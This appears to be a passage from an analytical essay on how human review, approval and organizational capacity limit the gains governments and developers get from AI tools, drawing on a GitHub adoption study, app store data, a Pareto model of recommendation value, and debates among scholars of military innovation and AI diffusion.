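The best test of the weak-link idea is *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, since many supposed non-adopters in the same year were probably using AI privately. The tools were autocomplete that suggests code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a whole task alone.

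| Stage of the work | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink at each of the five stages that lead from written code to a software release. The researchers fitted their model to the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code, and got a σ of 0.25. With their values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9 percent. In practice, autocomplete raised releases by 10 percent.

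With agents added, releases rose by 30 percent, more than three times that limit. Agents can also prepare commits and pull requests, which leaves developers less to do at those stages. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving closer to the release as the tools improve, and that the gap between coding and releasing may narrow. In under four years, a limit that looked firm for one kind of tool was exceeded with another, though people still held back most of the gain.

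The number of releases is an imperfect measure of output. A release can contain any amount of new code, and many projects publish on a schedule. Curl normally publishes a release every eight weeks, so faster coding might improve each release without increasing the number of releases. The developers also weren't assigned tools at random, although the researchers found no sign that adopters were already pulling ahead before they started using them.

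App store figures suggest that users are a further bottleneck. Developers published about 100,000 new iPhone apps in April 2026, at least twice the monthly number in early 2025. But the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly level, and the share of new apps with fewer than 10 ratings rose from 79 to 86 percent. Either the extra apps are worse or people have no more time to try them, and the data don't show which. Government advice to farmers and public health warnings also need people's attention, though a ministry's bridge inspections don't.

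Other estimates of how much AI helps programmers vary widely. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States but has raised quarterly output of online code by only 3.6 percent. The output figure is an average over all programmers, many of whom barely use AI, so it doesn't contradict the larger gains among adopters. The estimates also go out of date quickly. In early 2025, METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities, found that AI tools made experienced developers about 20 percent slower. It couldn't get a reliable answer from a second experiment begun that August, because too many developers refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI.

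### If only a few outputs matter

These calculations measure how much of the tools' work officials can read, but a government may need only a little of it. One vaccine design or one warning of an invasion could be worth more than everything else the tools produce in a year. If so, it hardly matters that officials can't read the rest.

The size of this effect depends on how unevenly value is spread. In a Pareto distribution, which often describes things like fortunes and city sizes, the share of outputs worth more than x falls in proportion to x^(−α), where a smaller exponent α means greater inequality. The most valuable fraction q of the outputs then holds

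q^(1 − 1/α)

of the total value. If α is 1.2, the top 1 percent holds 46 percent of the value. The invented agency's committee, which decides 10 of 1,000 recommendations a day, could therefore capture nearly half of the possible benefit if somebody always gave it the best 10. Picking 10 at random would capture 1 percent.

The result is sensitive to α. The top 1 percent of recommendations accounts for only 10 percent of the value when α is 2, and less than 5 percent when α is 3. Nobody has measured α for a ministry's recommendations, and it probably differs a great deal between areas such as medical research and routine inspections.

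Ranking is also never perfect. Suppose a sorting tool estimates each recommendation's value, and two thirds of its estimates fall within a certain factor of the truth. With α at 1.2, the 10 highest estimates would capture these shares of the value on average:

| Typical error in the estimates | Share of value captured |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Factor of 2 | 44% |
| Factor of 3 | 41% |
| Factor of 10 | 29% |
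| Factor of 100 | 14% |

(For the smaller errors, the share is close to 46 percent multiplied by e^(−0.1τ²), where τ is the standard deviation of the error in the logarithm of the value.)

An output worth thousands of times more than an ordinary one still ranks high when its value is underestimated tenfold, so random errors do less damage than one might expect. The few-outputs objection is therefore stronger than it first appears from ranking errors such as those in Project Glasswing.

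Systematic errors are worse. Over many days, the best recommendation of each day would supply 29 percent of all the value. If the sorting tool always missed that one and got the rest right, the committee's share would fall from 46 percent to about 18 percent. A tool that learned from past approvals could easily make this error, since the most valuable ideas may least resemble what officials approved before. If the tool instead couldn't assess half of the recommendations, whatever their value, the committee's share would be about 26 percent.

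The objection also ignores the harm a bad recommendation can do. A persuasive but mistaken plan for an air strike can do far more harm than a good one does good, and it may well rank near the top. The agency can at least check the 10 recommendations that reach the committee, since its analysts have 800 hours a day, enough to spend 80 hours on each.

Whoever sets the ranking also gains power over the committee, which can't approve what it never sees. Howard Smith, a segregationist congressman from Virginia, had this kind of power as chairman of the House Rules Committee, which decides which bills reach a vote. In 1957 most of the House supported a civil rights bill, but Smith delayed it by leaving Washington, saying he had to see about a barn that had burned on his farm. The official who decides how a sorting tool weighs lives against money, or one region against another, could have a similar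 influence and attract much less notice.

An agency can limit this influence with little loss of value by reserving 2 of the committee's 10 places for recommendations picked by another office or at random. The other 8 places still capture 44 percent of the value. Analysts could also spend half their day on the chosen recommendations and half on about 500 of the rejected ones, at 48 minutes each, which would show them what the ranking tends to leave out.

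Even an outstanding output has to pass through the later steps. The vaccine design still needed trials, factories and people to give the injections. A government with only a few outputs to handle can read them all, but it may not be able to act on them much faster.

Destructive uses are an exception, because human attention limits defence much more than attack. Jones warns that weak links may slow the benefits of AI while speeding up the risks, because damaging one link can do great harm. A state that wants to shut down a rival's power grid may need only one usable flaw and one decision to exploit it. The rival has to work through all its vendors, engineers and budget offices to find and repair many flaws.

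### Rivals have bureaucracies too

A slow approval process is a handicap only if somebody else has a faster one. Suppose two states each need 90 days of analysis for a decision, and approvals take 10 days in the first and 20 in the second. Without tools, they need 100 and 110 days, so the second state takes 10% longer. With tools that make the analysis 1,000 times faster, they need 10.09 and 20.09 days, so the second takes about twice as long. Both states decide faster with the tools, but the same 10-day gap in approval time puts the second at a much larger relative disadvantage.

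In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the American political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that how quickly a state adopts a military innovation depends on how much the innovation costs and how far an organization has to change to use it. Expensive innovations that need little reorganization favour rich, established powers. Cheap innovations that need a lot of reorganization favour newer or more flexible organizations, which can then overtake the old leaders.

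Aircraft carriers were expensive and disruptive. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by 1941 the American and Japanese navies were ahead in using them. One common explanation is that the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the interwar period, so two services had to agree on designs and training.

AI tools probably resemble the disruptive kind more than the expensive kind, at least for a government that rents them. Training a leading model is very expensive, but using one is cheap compared with building a carrier, and rivals can often get something similar. *Who is using AI to code?* calls the American lead over other countries in using AI for programming modest and shrinking. If the tools spread this easily, differences between states will depend more on the organizations that use them. Horowitz's cases involved weapons and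 tactics, though, so they are a weaker guide to how tax offices adapt.

Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, looks at whole economies. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a technology with many uses, such as electricity, gives the greatest advantage to the country that spreads it through the most industries, even if another country invented it. In his account, the United States rose to economic leadership in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries by spreading machine-based manufacturing widely, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. Germany was ahead in chemicals, but this did not give it the same economic lead.

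If Ding's argument holds for governments, a state with good tools and trained staff in forty ordinary agencies could gain more than a state with a brilliant system in its intelligence service. But his evidence comes from three industrial revolutions that each took decades, so the state with the brilliant system could still gain more in a crisis that lasts a week.

When both sides of a contest use AI, their gains may also cancel out. If two trade ministries both use superhuman AI to draft negotiating positions, their deals may be no better, and both will have more to read. But a better harvest forecast helps a country whether or not its neighbours have one. So falling behind a rival is a serious concern for armed forces and spies, as Gwern's argument implies, but it matters much less for most government work.

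### Slow adoption, scarce judgment or rapid rebuilding

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to change institutions slowly. In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that law, regulation and habit create many of the bottlenecks, so better AI can't remove them. They add that earlier technology has already automated much of what is easy to automate. They also cite American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* divide the process into four stages, which are inventing a method, building products from it, early adoption, and adaptation, when people and organizations change how they work.

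Factory electrification is a common precedent in arguments about these limits. The economic historian Paul David wrote in 1990 that electric motors supplied about 5 percent of the power for machinery in American factories around 1900 and more than half only by about 1920. Factories gained most after their owners stopped driving every machine from one central shaft, gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. The gains took decades to arrive but were very large, so the precedent does not support a permanent ceiling.

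Organizations that adopted AI quickly in risky work are harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. They had expected caution and regulation to slow such uses, but Maven doubled its users within nine months of 2026, and the American military relied on it for a war while evidence about its accuracy was still poor. They could reply that user counts are a bad measure of adoption. They point out that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose its more capable "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after their release. But that reply makes their view hard to test, and they write that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone doubt it. They do accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

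They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. If they are right, no reorganization would give a foreign ministry a superhuman forecaster of elections, because the limit would be how predictable elections are.

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI makes people more important in war. They treat AI as a tool that makes prediction easier, which makes good data and judgment about what a prediction is for more valuable. Both are often lacking in war, because enemies hide and deceive, and commanders disagree about their aims. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect armed forces that adopt AI to become more complicated, and rivals to attack each other's data and judgment.

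The strike on the school at Minab fits the part of Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument about data, since the target entry was years out of date. It fits the part about judgment less well. If careful judgment had become more valuable to the Pentagon, it might have hired more specialists in civilian harm, but it had cut them. The software company in He and colleagues' study tripled its volume of changes with only one and a half times as many reviewers. Both organizations used less judgment per decision. Goldfarb and Lindsay can answer that judgment may be valuable even when leaders refuse to pay for it, and Minab suggests how much harm that refusal can do.

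The experiments in which people made a good tool's answers worse mostly don't undermine the view that machines will take over prediction while people supply the judgment. Answering a question about food stamp rules counts as prediction here, because the question has a correct answer. Judgment is closer to deciding what a playground is for. Language models that propose aims and priorities along with their forecasts are a harder challenge to this view, because an official who accepts all of it has let the tool supply some of the judgment.

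Other people expect organizations to rebuild themselves around AI within a few years. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits hold back its progress. One reason to take this view seriously is that large organizations have changed very fast under pressure. American factories built about 2,000 military aircraft in 1939 and about 96,000 in 1944. Developers' refusal to work without AI, only a few years after the first coding assistants appeared, also suggests that habits can change faster than the history of electric motors implies.

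*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticizes writers who expect artificial general intelligence to dissolve the "dross and cruft of human institutions". Some of what looks like cruft protects people. Australia's Robodebt scheme would have been worse if a fast rebuild had removed the legal check on benefit debts. The comparison with wartime factories is also optimistic, since those factories had almost unlimited money and everyone agreed on what they should make.

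The idea of rapid rebuilding is weakest at explaining why so little has changed in offices that already have the tools. The British government's trials found that staff saved time but gave no robust evidence of higher productivity. In a survey by Deloitte, a consultancy that sells help with such projects, only 15 percent of organizations had reached large-scale use of many AI agents working together. Supporters can fairly say that most of this evidence concerns early tools and that better agents will need less help from the people around them. But in August 2026, with much better tools on the market, the US Army still planned to take until 2032 to finish equipping its divisions with a common network.
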